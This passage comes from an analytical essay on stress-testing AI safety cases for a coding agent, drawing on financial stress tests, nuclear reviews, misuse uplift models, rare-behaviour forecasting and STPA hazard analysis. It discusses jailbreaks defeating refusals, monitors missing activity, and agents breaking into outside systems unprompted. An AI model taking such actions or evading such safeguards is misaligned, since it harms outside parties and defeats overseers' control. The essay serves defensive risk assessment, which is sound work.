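In the worst scenario within a distance of 4, moving the exchange rate alone produced 65.3% of the loss, while moving GDP alone or the foreign interest rate alone each produced less than 1%. About a third of the loss appeared only when the variables moved together.

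For the portfolio of francs lent to safer borrowers, the worst case within a distance of 4 was a weaker franc, which slightly reduced the bank's income. Within a distance of 6, the worst case was a much stronger franc, which caused heavy losses. Someone who tested only moderate changes would have prepared for a move in the wrong direction. This is another reason for the coding agent's developer to include a level beyond the planned release.

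The worst case that a search finds can also depend on how many variables describe the system. An earlier approach searched the region that contains a fixed share of the total probability, such as 95%. Breuer and colleagues cite a case in which one risk manager described a bond portfolio with 150 variables and another described the same portfolio with 310, and the second calculated a maximum loss 1.4 times as large. A boundary set by Mahalanobis distance doesn't have this problem, which would help a developer who could describe tool access as one variable or as twenty.

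But the method is hard to apply to tool access, because nobody knows how many standard deviations separate "no internet" from "approved sites". The formula suits quantities such as the number of attacks or the reviewers' workload better than yes-or-no decisions. It also assumes that the variables follow a distribution from a well-behaved family, and Breuer and colleagues estimate their distribution from historical data.

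A scenario's distance is measured from the expected case, which may differ from the present one. If the developer has decided to launch the successor, the planned release has a distance of about zero, so it is the baseline rather than a stress scenario. The stress test should cover cases where the launch attracts far more attackers than expected or the model turns out stronger than its early tests suggested.

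### Searching for harmful shifts in existing data

A developer with good records of how people use a system can search for dangerous changes without new tests. In *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022) developed such a method for predictive models. It estimates how much a model's average error could rise if the mix of cases changed by a limited amount.

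Thams and colleagues use the example of a model that diagnoses a disease from a patient's age, whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test, and the result. Doctors test sick patients more often, so the model learns to treat a test order as a sign of disease, whatever the result. If the hospital changes its testing policy, this clue becomes misleading. They represent the change with a set of numbers, δ, that shift the log-odds of a test for sick and healthy patients. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the chance that a patient is tested and the chance that they aren't.) A parametric robustness set contains every situation that δ can produce within chosen bounds. Without bounds, the worst case is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones, which isn't worth preparing for.

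Calculating the error for every possible δ would be slow and unreliable, so they approximate it:

error after the shift ≈ present error + δᵀg + ½ δᵀHδ

The vector g is how quickly the error starts to rise as each number in δ changes, and H is how that rate changes. The entries of H that involve two different numbers in δ measure interactions between changes. Thams and colleagues show how to estimate both from the existing data. An efficient algorithm then finds the most harmful δ up to a given size. The approximation is most reliable for small shifts. Its possible error grows with the square of the shift's size, and with how much the shift alters the relationship between the model's mistakes and the changing variable.

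The researchers tested the method on a program that guesses gender from photographs of faces. They used artificial faces so that they could generate new ones after each shift and measure the program's true accuracy. They could vary 31 numbers, and a small worst-case shift lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average. In a typical case, the shift made older women bald 10.9% of the time instead of 4.7% and made young women wear lipstick less often, which suggests that the program relied on these features. None of 400 random shifts of the same size lowered accuracy as much. The method's approximation found a more harmful shift than a standard method that reweights the data directly in 96 of 100 simulations, and took about 0.01 seconds instead of 2.14. When the researchers allowed shifts four times as large, accuracy fell by an average of 23 points.

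The coding agent's developer could apply this to logs from the 50 firms to estimate which shift in the mix of programming languages, task lengths and security-related requests would most increase the share of harmful changes. The developer would need to have recorded these features, since Thams and colleagues say their method works only if the relevant variables are in the data. They also warn that it can give false confidence if the chosen shifts leave out important real-world changes.

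For the planned release, the method's greatest limitation is that it can only change how common existing kinds of cases are. The logs contain no sessions with internet access, so reweighting them cannot show what the agent would do with it. They also cannot show how a model that does not exist yet would behave. The developer could use the method to identify problems that might arise with a new group of customers who resemble some of the old ones, but would still need to test the successor.

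### Working back from failure

A reverse stress test starts from failure and works back to the conditions that would produce it. In the hypothetical misuse calculation, the safety case fails if the risk rises 20 times. If only the number of attempts rose, it would have to rise 20 times. If attempts and the chance of passing the safeguards rose equally, each would need to rise about 4.5 times. If the chance of success rose equally as well, each would need to rise only about 2.7 times, since 2.7 × 2.7 × 2.7 is about 20.

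A developer who starts by imagining dramatic events could easily overlook a scenario in which none of the three quantities even triples, because it sounds mild. But if the quantities are independent and equally uncertain on a logarithmic scale, that scenario is the most plausible way to reach the limit. After identifying the conditions for failure, the developer can ask the people who run the service whether they expect those conditions to occur.

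The largest example of working towards failure comes from nuclear power. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, European governments ordered a review of every nuclear power plant in the EU. *Nuclear safety stress tests*, a page by the European nuclear regulators' group ENSREG, describes the tests as targeted reassessments of safety margins under extraordinary events such as earthquakes and floods. Operators assessed their own plants, national regulators checked the results, and teams from other countries reviewed the regulators' reports. The tests covered more than 140 reactors in 15 EU countries, and plants in Switzerland and Ukraine.

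FANC's *"Belgian Stress tests" specifications* (2011), the Belgian version of the instructions, required the operator to estimate the earthquake severity above which the plant would inevitably lose a basic safety function or suffer severe fuel damage. For floods, the operator had to find the water level the plant could withstand and identify which buildings and equipment would flood first.

The operator also had to look for cliff edges, points where safety suddenly gets much worse. Water may rise a metre behind a dike without doing harm, then flood the plant if it rises a few centimetres more. Essential equipment running on batteries stops when they are empty.

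The instructions required operators to assume that protections failed one after another, however unlikely this was. Operators first assumed the loss of the electricity grid, then of the ordinary backup generators as well, and then of any other backup source. At each stage they had to say how long the plant could last without outside help. They also considered losing all power and the main source of cooling together. If one event could plausibly disable several reactors on a site, they had to assume it did, so they could not count on borrowing equipment from a neighbouring reactor.

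The answers were useful because they were specific. According to the Stress Test Peer Review Board's *Peer review report* (2012), fuel would typically begin to heat up 1 to 10 hours after the most severe total loss of cooling if nobody intervened. EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2012)571* (2012), which reproduces part of the European Commission's report on the tests, lists four reactors where operators would have had less than an hour to restore safety functions after losing all electrical power, the main cooling source, or both. Operators can act on such numbers by installing larger batteries or keeping a mobile generator nearby.

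The coding agent's developer could run the same kind of test on human review. They would give engineers 20 changes a day, some with planted faults, then 40, 80 and 160, and record the share of faults the engineers caught at each workload. The catch rate might decline slowly at first, then collapse once engineers started approving changes unread. The workload at which it collapsed would be the cliff edge, which the developer could compare with the workload they expect after launch.

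Developers could also remove the safeguards one at a time. In the first scenario, someone finds a jailbreak that defeats the model's refusals. In the next, the monitor also misses the resulting activity. In the third, the attacker has hundreds of accounts as well, so cutting off one doesn't stop the attack. For each scenario, the developer would estimate how quickly staff would notice and stop the agent, and how much damage it could do before then. Knight Capital's losses built up in only 45 minutes, so a response that takes a few hours might offer no protection. The developer should also assume that a jailbreak that works at one firm works at all of them, just as one event can affect several reactors on the same site.

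In Europe, countries most often skipped the most original part of the tests. The peer reviewers found that raising the flood level step by step "proved to be fruitful", but only a small number of countries had done it. Many argued that a flood above the level their plants were built for was too unlikely to evaluate. The reviewers accepted this only where local geography made such a flood practically impossible. They suggested that countries had too little time and no agreed method for assessing cliff edges. An AI developer would have the same two problems when stress-testing a safety case.

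Greenpeace's *Critical Review of EU Stress Test* (2012) criticized the tests for ignoring ageing equipment and design faults. Pistner (2015), in *EU-Stresstest*, observed that they focused on robustness rather than on revising the conditions each plant was built to withstand. A stress test of a safety case could also miss existing faults. If the coding agent's isolation was never as good as the developer believed, a test that assumes the original evidence is sound will calculate the margin from the wrong starting point.

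### Doing without a history

Breuer and colleagues could estimate correlations from records of economic growth, interest rates and exchange rates. An AI developer has only a few releases to estimate from, each with a different kind of model and different tools. One could reasonably object that any correlation the developer puts into the formula is invented, and that this makes the resulting distance seem more rigorous than it is.

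The objection is right about the precision, but it matters less than it seems for the coding agent because the agent's developer decides most of the conditions. If the launch plan includes both open sign-up and internet access, the developer doesn't need historical data to know whether they will arrive together. The developer is still uncertain about what other people decide, such as how many attackers there are and how carefully engineers read the agent's output.

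The developer can ask experts about scenarios that have no historical data. *The Scenario Culture* (2019), a paper on scenario analysis in climate, energy and law, notes that scenarios rest on plausible assumptions about the future rather than extrapolations of the past, so a lack of history doesn't rule them out. Experts will find concrete questions easier to answer than abstract ones, so "If the agent writes three times as much code, what share will your team still read?" is better than "What is the correlation between output and review?"

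The nuclear stress tests show how expert judgement can go wrong. In reviewing natural hazards, the peer reviewers found that most countries had simply asserted that their plants had safety margins beyond the official requirements, which gave the reviewers no basis for considering improvements. An expert's answer is therefore most useful when it includes a number and a reason, so that others can check it later.

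Ranges avoid the need to agree on a single number. The developer can repeat the calculation with every correlation that anyone on the team considers reasonable:

| Correlation | Distance if both variables rise by 2 | Distance if one rises by 2 and the other stays at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 4.00 | 2.31 |
| 0 | 2.83 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| 0.8 | 2.11 | 3.33 |
| 0.9 | 2.05 | 4.59 |

The joint change is more plausible than the single change when the correlation is above 0.5, so the team only has to agree on whether it exceeds 0.5. If the team has decided to test every scenario within a distance of 3, the joint change qualifies at any correlation of 0 or above. The team would have reason to leave it out only if the correlation were clearly negative, for instance because the firm hires more reviewers whenever the agent's output rises.

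Ranges for the correlations become unwieldy with more variables, since ten variables have 45 correlations. It may then be better to drop the correlations and search for the worst case within limits that the developer sets directly, such as "no more than ten times as many attackers". However, the search may return something absurd, like the hospital that tests only healthy people. Breuer and colleagues warn that when alarming results come from very implausible scenarios, managers don't know whether to act. Someone has to decide whether each result could happen, which still requires expert judgement, but judging one concrete scenario is easier than estimating 45 correlations.

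There is a case for ignoring plausibility when choosing scenarios in which safeguards are lost. The Stress Test Peer Review Board advised against using low risk estimates to exclude scenarios from accident planning, especially if the consequences would be very serious. Estimates of small probabilities are often the least reliable numbers in a safety case, and they are even less reliable for a new model. A scenario chosen this way shows how many safeguards have to fail before the system does and how much time the developer would have. However, it can't by itself show that a release is unsafe, because every system fails if enough of its protections do.

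For the coding agent, a sensible first set might contain 13 scenarios: the nine runs of the covering array, the planned release, and three versions of the planned release, each missing one safeguard (refusals, monitoring or account checks). The developer could assess some of these without running tests. Run 3, for instance, has no review, so the developer can already tell that the old Review claim fails there. Even testing Isolation in all 13 scenarios would take 3,900 attempts instead of 24,300.

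## Parameter-level shocks: changing the numbers in a risk model

For some scenarios, the developer only needs to recalculate risk after a parameter-level shock, which changes one or more numbers in a risk model but not its structure. The hypothetical misuse calculation was an example, since its three numbers rose but its formula stayed the same. Such shocks take almost no effort to try, so a developer can run thousands of combinations. But the results are only as good as the risk model, so it matters where its formula and numbers come from.

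### Measuring safeguards in time

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) builds a risk model into a complete argument. Its hypothetical developer has an AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm, so the developer cannot use an inability argument and instead argues that safeguards keep the added harm below a threshold. The safeguards include refusal training, classifiers that check requests and answers, identity checks, account bans and quick repairs when someone finds a jailbreak. The paper defines a novice as a person with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt as a novice spending more than two weeks trying to cause the harm.

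The argument depends on how much time the safeguards add for an attacker. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the path to harm, and red-teamers try to get them answered. The developer grades each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the assistant would be without safeguards). Each red-teamer's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent. Constant bans would make these curves erratic, so the developer tells red-teamers when it would have banned them but lets them continue, and adds the time they would have needed to get a new account to their time spent. A separate red team measures how long getting a new account takes. The developer then combines the curves and extrapolates them.

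To turn time into risk, the developer uses an uplift model, a calculation of how much an AI system adds to the expected harm from misuse. It has two main ingredients. A time-cost curve, p(t), gives the chance that an attempt succeeds if the attacker spends time t on it. A willingness-to-pay distribution, f(t), describes how much time attackers are prepared to spend. If there are a attempts a year and each success does damage D, the expected harm per year is

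R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral is the average chance of success across patient and impatient attackers. The uplift is the difference between two such risks:

Uplift = R(assistant with safeguards) − R(no assistant)

(The printed formula for the risk with no assistant contains the curve for an assistant without safeguards. This looks like a slip, because it contradicts the paper's own definitions.)

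Nobody can observe the time-cost curve for the safeguarded assistant directly. The developer starts from the curve for the assistant without safeguards, which experts estimate from capability tests, and delays it by the time spent on evasion:

p_with safeguards(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without safeguards(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests, Q is the number an attacker would make per week without safeguards, and E(r) is the time needed to evade the safeguards for all r requests. An attacker who needs 30 requests and would make 15 a week needs two weeks without safeguards. If evasion adds ten weeks, the same requests take 12 weeks. Many attackers give up before then, which is how the safeguards reduce the risk.

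The safety case built on this calculation rests on three claims: the assistant can add serious risk only through the path the experts modelled, the risk on this path stays below the threshold while the safeguards are in place, and the developer will keep them in place. Most of the evidence concerns the second claim. For the case to hold, the test requests must represent real ones, the red-teamers must be more competent than the average novice, the model must behave in the tests as it does in use, and the experts must choose cautious numbers. The developer must also respond within a month if the estimated risk rises towards the threshold.

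Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They list six assumptions and admit that some are false, but argue that a developer can make them all conservative. This is harder when capability and deployment conditions change together. For example, they assume that the number of attempts per year is fixed, although easier attacks may attract more attackers, and that attempts are independent, although one published jailbreak helps everyone. They also assume that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes, although a stronger assistant might also increase the damage from a successful attempt.

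### Which numbers a change moves

To use the model for a stress test, the developer has to translate each changed condition into changed numbers. For a misuse model of this kind, the translation might look like this:

| Change | Numbers it is likely to move |
|---|---|
| Stronger model | Work per attempt falls; evasion time may rise or fall |
| Open sign-up | Attempts rise; evasion time falls as more people find and share jailbreaks |
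| Weaker identity checks | Evasion time falls, because a banned attacker gets a new account sooner |
| New tools | Work per attempt falls; damage per success may rise |
| Better-defended targets | Chance of success and damage fall, with or without the assistant |

Most rows contain more than one number, so a developer who represents open sign-up as five times the attempts, with evasion time unchanged, has tested only half of that condition. It is safer to start from the condition and work out how it would change every number than to shock the numbers one at a time.

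Clymer and colleagues simulate one severe shock, a universal jailbreak that makes all the safeguards useless at a chosen moment. With their example numbers, the risk takes three months to reach the threshold, because attackers still need time to finish their attempts. But Clymer and colleagues assume the jailbreak does not change how many people make an attempt or when they start. News of a working jailbreak could well change both, and the three-month estimate would then be too optimistic.

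### Four numbers at once

A simplified, invented example shows how the numbers combine. There are 1,000 people who would like to misuse an assistant, and the share willing to spend at least t weeks on it is exp(−t/4), so their mean willingness is four weeks. An attempt takes ten weeks of evasion and two weeks of work. Each completed attempt has a 0.001 chance of success. (In the model by Clymer and colleagues, the chance rises gradually with time.) In general,

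successes per year = N × exp(−(E + W)/m) × s

where N is the number of actors, E the weeks of evasion, W the weeks of work, m the mean willingness and s the chance of success. At the start, exp(−12/4) is about 5%, so roughly 50 people complete an attempt each year and the expected number of successes is 0.050, or one every 20 years.

| What changes | Actors | Weeks per attempt | Mean willingness (weeks) | Successes per year | Multiple of baseline |
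|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 12 | 4 | 0.050 | 1 |
| Evasion takes half as long | 1,000 | 7 | 4 | 0.174 | 3.5 |
| Five times the actors | 5,000 | 12 | 4 | 0.249 | 5 |
| One week of work instead of two | 1,000 | 11 | 4 | 0.064 | 1.3 |
| Mean willingness doubles | 1,000 | 12 | 8 | 0.223 | 4.5 |
| All four | 5,000 | 6 | 8 | 2.36 | 47 |

A developer who had only the separate results would get the wrong combined rate by either adding or multiplying them. Adding the four increases to the baseline gives 0.56 successes a year, which is too low. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 100 times the baseline, or 5.0 a year, which is too high. A developer who relied on the sum would approve a release that exceeds a limit of one success a year, while one who relied on the product would reject a release that meets a limit of three.

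Multiplying the two effects gives the wrong answer because the effect of a shorter evasion time depends on how long attackers are willing to spend. Halving the evasion time saves five weeks, which multiplies successes by exp(5/4), or 3.5, when attackers are willing to spend four weeks on average. When they are willing to spend eight, it multiplies successes by only exp(5/8), or 1.9, since more of them would have persisted anyway. The figure of 5.0 a year would require all 5,000 people to complete a six-week attempt, but under the formula only 47% do.

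With other changes, multiplying the separate ratios gives too low an answer. Suppose the developer starts reporting attackers to the police, which cuts mean willingness to two weeks, while a new jailbreak halves the evasion time. Multiplying the ratios predicts 0.009 successes a year, but the formula gives 0.030, about 3.5 times as many, because impatient attackers respond more strongly to a shortcut. Putting all the changed numbers into the formula together avoids this error, which is easy to make when the security team reports one ratio, the capability team reports another, and a manager combines them.

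The example also doesn't subtract the successes that would occur without the assistant, which is necessary to measure uplift. If an attempt takes 16 weeks without the assistant, the original actors would achieve 0.018 successes a year on their own, and the assistant adds 0.031. Doubling willingness raises the total to 0.223 and the successes without the assistant to 0.135. The uplift is then 0.088, which is 2.8 times its old value, while the total is 4.5 times its old value. A developer with a limit on total harm could therefore fail a test that a developer with a limit on uplift would pass.

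The average willingness can hide a small group of very determined people. Suppose the share willing to spend t weeks were 1/(1 + t/8)³, which also has a mean of four weeks. At 12 weeks, this gives only slightly more people, 6.4% instead of 5.0%. But if the developer strengthened the safeguards until an attempt took 40 weeks, about 100 times as many people would persist under this curve as under the exponential one. Expert surveys are unlikely to show which curve is right, so a developer who relies on very strong safeguards should calculate the risk with both.

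### A larger user base exposes rarer behaviour

More users can also bring out behaviour too rare to appear in any test. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the example of a model that complies with a forbidden request for one prompt in a hundred million. An evaluation with a million prompts would probably include no such prompt, but a deployment with ten billion would include about a hundred. Realistic simulations of use have the same limit. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that OpenAI's deployment simulation, which estimates how common a behaviour will be, loses resolution when the behaviour is rare enough.

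*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to forecast rare unwanted behaviour. A single answer shows only whether the model misbehaved, so the method measures each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Even when the model behaves well in every test, some queries are more likely than others to produce a failure. The highest of these probabilities tend to rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows.

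They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. For the highest scores, log S(ψ) is often close to a straight line, aψ + b. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. The score that one query in n exceeds is then

ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

In terms of probabilities, every tenfold increase in the number of queries divides the logarithm of the worst query's probability by a constant. Here is an invented case in which the constant is 1.5 and the test has 1,000 queries:

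| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

A tester who asked each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no failures. After launch, someone who found the worst of a million queries would need only about 15 tries to get a failure.

Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on Claude models from 2024, mostly with queries meant to elicit information about dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. On average, the forecasts missed by 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about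 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining forecasts must have missed by a factor of several thousand on average. Because the probabilities were tiny, the average absolute error was still below 0.02.

They also forecast the chance that at least one answer in the whole deployment shows the behaviour. With p₁ to pₙ as the elicitation probabilities of the n queries, that chance is

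1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The combined risk across a deployment can be high even if no single query is dangerous, because many small chances add up. Forecasts of this risk from 1,000 test queries to deployments of up to 500,000 missed by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average. The method therefore works for increases of up to about three orders of magnitude in the number of queries, but a single forecast number would make it look more reliable than it is. Deployments of billions of queries are far outside the range Jones and colleagues checked, although they expect the forecasts to extend that far.

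Schwarzer and Niekum tested the same method on real user prompts that a dataset marks as toxic, measuring the chance that a response begins with an offensive word. They used eleven open models with up to 32 billion parameters. For every model, the typical forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst deployment size, the true probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast, and this error did not consistently grow or shrink with model size. Part of the error may come from the test sets, which had only 44 prompts. For some other scores on the same dataset, such as response length, the forecasts tended to be too high, probably because those scores approach a maximum, while a straight-line forecast continues past it.

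### When the kinds of query change as well

The forecast assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same mix. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the two mixes differ, but they note that the deployment mix might change because attackers adapt to the model or because users put it to new uses as its capabilities grow. In the second case, capability and deployment conditions change together. A launch that opens the coding agent to anyone who signs up would change both the number and the kinds of queries.

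The forecast can fail even when the mix of queries stays the same, if one dangerous kind is rare. If that kind makes up one query in 10,000, a test with 1,000 queries has about a 90% chance of containing none, while a deployment with 100,000 almost certainly contains some. When the test contains none, the line through its scores describes only the ordinary queries.

Forecasts get worse when the mix of prompts changes. Schwarzer and Niekum tested this in a game where a model must keep a password secret. When they drew the test prompts from the mildest family and the deployment prompts from the other families, the squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. The typical miss grew from about 1.8 to 3.7 orders of magnitude, or from a factor of roughly 60 to roughly 5,000.

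Schwarzer and Niekum prove that a developer cannot rule this out by checking that new queries resemble the old ones on average. In their construction, two in every N deployment queries belong to a dangerous new kind. When N is large, that is too few to affect standard measures of overall similarity, but a deployment of N queries will still contain two of them on average. The gap between the forecast and the worst case can be arbitrarily large.

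An upper limit on how much more common the dangerous queries become is more useful. If queries above some level of danger are at most ρ times as common after the launch as in the test, the developer can forecast for ρ × n queries instead of n. In the invented table, a launch with 100,000 queries and a tenfold increase in dangerous ones would need the figure for a million queries (1 in 15) instead of the figure for 100,000 (1 in 60). This removes the error due to the changed mix, but the forecast can still be wrong for all the earlier reasons. The developer also has to justify the value of ρ, and cannot use the logs from the 50 firms to do so for requests that become possible only with internet access.

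Some methods represent the mix of users explicitly. *SCARCE* (2026) models a large benign population with an adjustable fraction of attackers, and estimates how likely a safety violation is in each turn of conversation. Suppose a launch brings ten times as many queries and the attackers' share rises from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000. Attackers then send 100 times as many queries, but a forecast based on volume alone would predict only a tenfold increase.

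A random split of one dataset does not test for any of this. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts of worst-case risk on unseen queries. But the researchers made 25 paraphrases of each of 309 original queries and randomly divided the resulting 7,725 between evaluation and deployment, so the evaluation set contained paraphrases of nearly every deployment query. The result is good evidence about more users of the same kind, but provides little evidence about new kinds of users.

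Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that its failures are easier to forecast. They fine-tuned a small model with the forecast error as part of the training objective, which cut the squared error in the password game by a factor of about 60. Training worked about as well when the test and deployment prompts came from different families, but it needed samples of the deployment prompts, so it could not have prepared the model for a shift nobody anticipated. The training also creates a problem for a safety case, because it changes the model the developer has already tested. A gentler version that barely altered the model improved the forecast by a factor of only about four.

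### Uncertain inputs in a larger model

The calculations so far have used one value for each input, but Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) used ranges in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from simple phishing to espionage by highly capable institutions. For each, they multiplied the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. The attacker has to complete every step, so the chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each one. If an attack has eight steps and AI raises the chance of completing each from 50% to 60%, the chance of completing all eight more than quadruples, from 0.4% to 1.7%.

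The researchers linked these factors to two benchmarks of hacking skill. Experts gave a best guess for each factor, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range, assuming an AI system that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. A single change in capability can therefore move many numbers together, as it would in practice. Nine human experts provided estimates for one of the nine risk models, which covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five different experts, provided estimates for all nine models.

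A Monte Carlo simulation then draws random values from the ranges many times and calculates the harm for each draw. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, sets out the full procedure. All the values in each draw come from the same expert, which keeps a pessimist's high estimates together. If the simulation mixed experts, one expert's high estimates would often be combined with another's low ones, and extreme results would look rarer than they should.

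In seven of the nine models, expected harm was higher with the best AI available in October 2025 than without AI, and significantly higher again with an AI that could solve the hardest benchmark tasks. No single factor drove the increase across the models. In the other two, which covered espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, expected harm fell with the 2025 AI. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to estimates that AI tools would hinder or mislead attackers. These estimates lowered several factors slightly, which together had a large effect on the total. The simulated experts had also often given narrower, more symmetrical ranges for attacks with AI than for attacks without it. Cutting off the high end of a skewed range lowers its average, so part of the apparent effect of AI came from how the estimators expressed their uncertainty.

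The uncertainty was large and grew with capability in almost every model. For ransomware attacks on smaller businesses, human experts could estimate an increase in total risk more than ten times as large as the simulated experts did. The two groups agreed on probabilities to within 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. The humans also disagreed with each other more about quantities than about probabilities. This complicates stress tests, because giving more users access to an AI system mainly changes quantities.

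Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures for now. A developer could still use such a model to check whether a decision depends on whose estimates are right. If a planned release stayed below the limit even with the most pessimistic expert's numbers, the disagreement would not affect that decision. If it crossed the limit with only some experts' numbers, the safety case would depend on which experts the developer chose to rely on. More data on one factor would probably not resolve this, since all four factors contributed similarly to the overall uncertainty.

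### What the formula leaves out

A developer can imitate some structural changes by using extreme numbers. In the four-number example, setting the evasion time to zero represents the complete loss of the safeguards and gives 0.61 successes a year, 12 times the baseline. This works because the developer already knows which safeguard to remove. The calculation cannot show whether the flaw that defeats one safeguard would also defeat another.

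Other changes don't correspond to any parameter in the formula. With no malicious users, the formula gives a risk of zero, whatever the other numbers are. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face with no malicious user directing them. Internet access could allow the coding agent to behave similarly, and a developer who varied only the number of attackers and their patience would miss that risk. Clymer and colleagues need a separate claim, based on expert judgement, that no path other than the modelled one matters.

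Attackers can also adapt to defences. Murray and colleagues give the example of Cl0p, a ransomware group that used to steal and encrypt its victims' files but now increasingly only steals them. A model of the old attack includes the chance that encryption succeeds as a factor in the risk calculation, so it underestimates the risk once attackers can skip that step. The developer could correct this by setting that chance to 1, but only after learning that the attackers have changed their method.

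## System-level shocks: changing how the system works

A system-level shock changes the structure of the risk model, such as the routes by which harm can happen or the connections between parts of the system. The formula in the hypothetical misuse calculation covers only deliberate attacks. An agent with internet access could also damage an outside computer during an ordinary task, so the formula needs a second term:

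R = (attempts × passing × success) + (tasks × unprompted harm)

With two million tasks a year and a 1 in 10 million chance of unprompted harm per task, the new term comes to 0.2 a year, which uses up the developer's whole limit.

Once the second term is in the formula, changing its value is a parameter-level shock. Whether a change counts as structural therefore depends on the risk model the developer starts with. A formula with more terms covers more futures, but someone has to think of each term first. The missing term may come from a new tool, agents that begin to communicate, safeguards that come to share a weakness, or people who change their behaviour.

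### When people adapt

Economists used to build models of whole economies from past data and use them to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued that such predictions were unsound. He wrote the models in the form

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ)

where y is the state of the economy, x the policy, θ a list of numbers estimated from past data, and ε random shocks. To try out a policy, an economist changed x and kept F and θ. But θ reflects how people decide what to buy and produce, and those decisions depend on the policies they expect. A new policy therefore changes θ too. If a government announces a temporary income tax, people will spend a larger share of the income they have left, because they know the tax will end. A model that used the old share would predict too large a fall in spending.

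Lucas accepted that the models forecast well in the short term, but he argued that this was no evidence they could predict the effects of a different policy. A misuse model has the same weakness. Suppose the developer's logs show that attackers give up after four weeks on average. The developer doubles the time it takes to get a new account and calculates how many more attackers will give up. But the longer wait may lead attackers to start buying verified accounts in bulk, and then the old figures no longer apply. Engineers may also adapt, reading changes less carefully after 50 good ones in a row.

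Lucas expected people to adapt slowly in most cases but immediately in some. The old numbers might therefore hold for a while after a launch, but the developer can't count on it. He also thought outsiders can predict people's responses only when both sides understand the new policy the same way. By that standard, the developer can better predict how customers will respond to a published rule than how attackers will respond to a secret safeguard.

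### Finding the missing routes

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding routes to harm that a risk model leaves out. Engineers use it in aviation, rail, car-making and defence. They look for ways in which people and machines could lose control of a process, which can happen even when every part works as designed. The method has four stages:

| Stage | What the analysts write down | Example for the coding agent |
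|---|---|---|
| Losses and hazards | Outcomes that nobody will accept, and states of the system that could lead to them | Loss: damage of more than $10 million. Hazard: many firms are running the same harmful code |
| Control structure | Who or what gives commands to what, and what information comes back | Engineers approve or reject the agent's changes after reading them |
| Unsafe control actions | Ways in which each command could lead to a hazard | An engineer approves a harmful change |
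| Loss scenarios | Reasons why this might happen | The engineer believes that someone else has checked the code |

The analysts look for unsafe control actions by asking whether each command could cause a hazard if nobody gives it, if somebody gives it wrongly, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it lasts too long or ends too soon. For example, the command "close this account" would come at the wrong time if the developer gave it after the agent had already sent its code elsewhere.

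Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied the method to a hypothetical AI agent that helps with research inside an AI company. Other researchers had already sketched a safety case for this setting. Mylius took one of 18 hazards, a leak of confidential data, and worked out how it could happen. In one scenario, staff notice a problem but delay shutting the agent down because managers want the research finished. In another, a command to reset the agent fails because of a bug, and nobody finds out because the system never checks that the reset worked.

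The analysis found several causes of failure that the earlier sketch had not made explicit, many of them involving people and organisations rather than software. This is only modest evidence for STPA. The sketch was never meant to be complete, and Mylius picked four unsafe control actions as illustrations. Nobody analysed the same system by another method, so a good workshop might have found the same causes. Mylius does not claim that only STPA could find them, and recommends a trial on a real system with information from its developer.

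For joint shifts, the most useful part of the paper is Mylius's description of how to build a safety case from the analysis. The top claim is that the system is safe to deploy in a certain context. It rests on claims that each loss cannot happen because the developer has prevented each hazard. Those claims rest on evidence that the developer has dealt with the unsafe control actions and their loss scenarios. When the developer changes a connection in the control structure, they can follow these links upwards to see which claims need new evidence.

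### The coding agent's control structure

The planned release changes the coding agent's control structure as follows:

| Part of the structure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Who can influence the agent | Staff at 50 vetted firms | Anyone who signs up, and anyone who writes a web page that the agent reads |
| Agent's access to outside computers | None | Downloads and uploads |
| Agent's contact with other customers' agents | None | Messages and code left on public sites |
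| What engineers approve | Every change | A sample of changes |
| What the developer can do about misuse | Cut off a known firm | Close an account whose owner can open another |

Sampled review changes only a number in the risk model, but access to outside computers and contact between agents each add a connection that makes a new kind of scenario possible.

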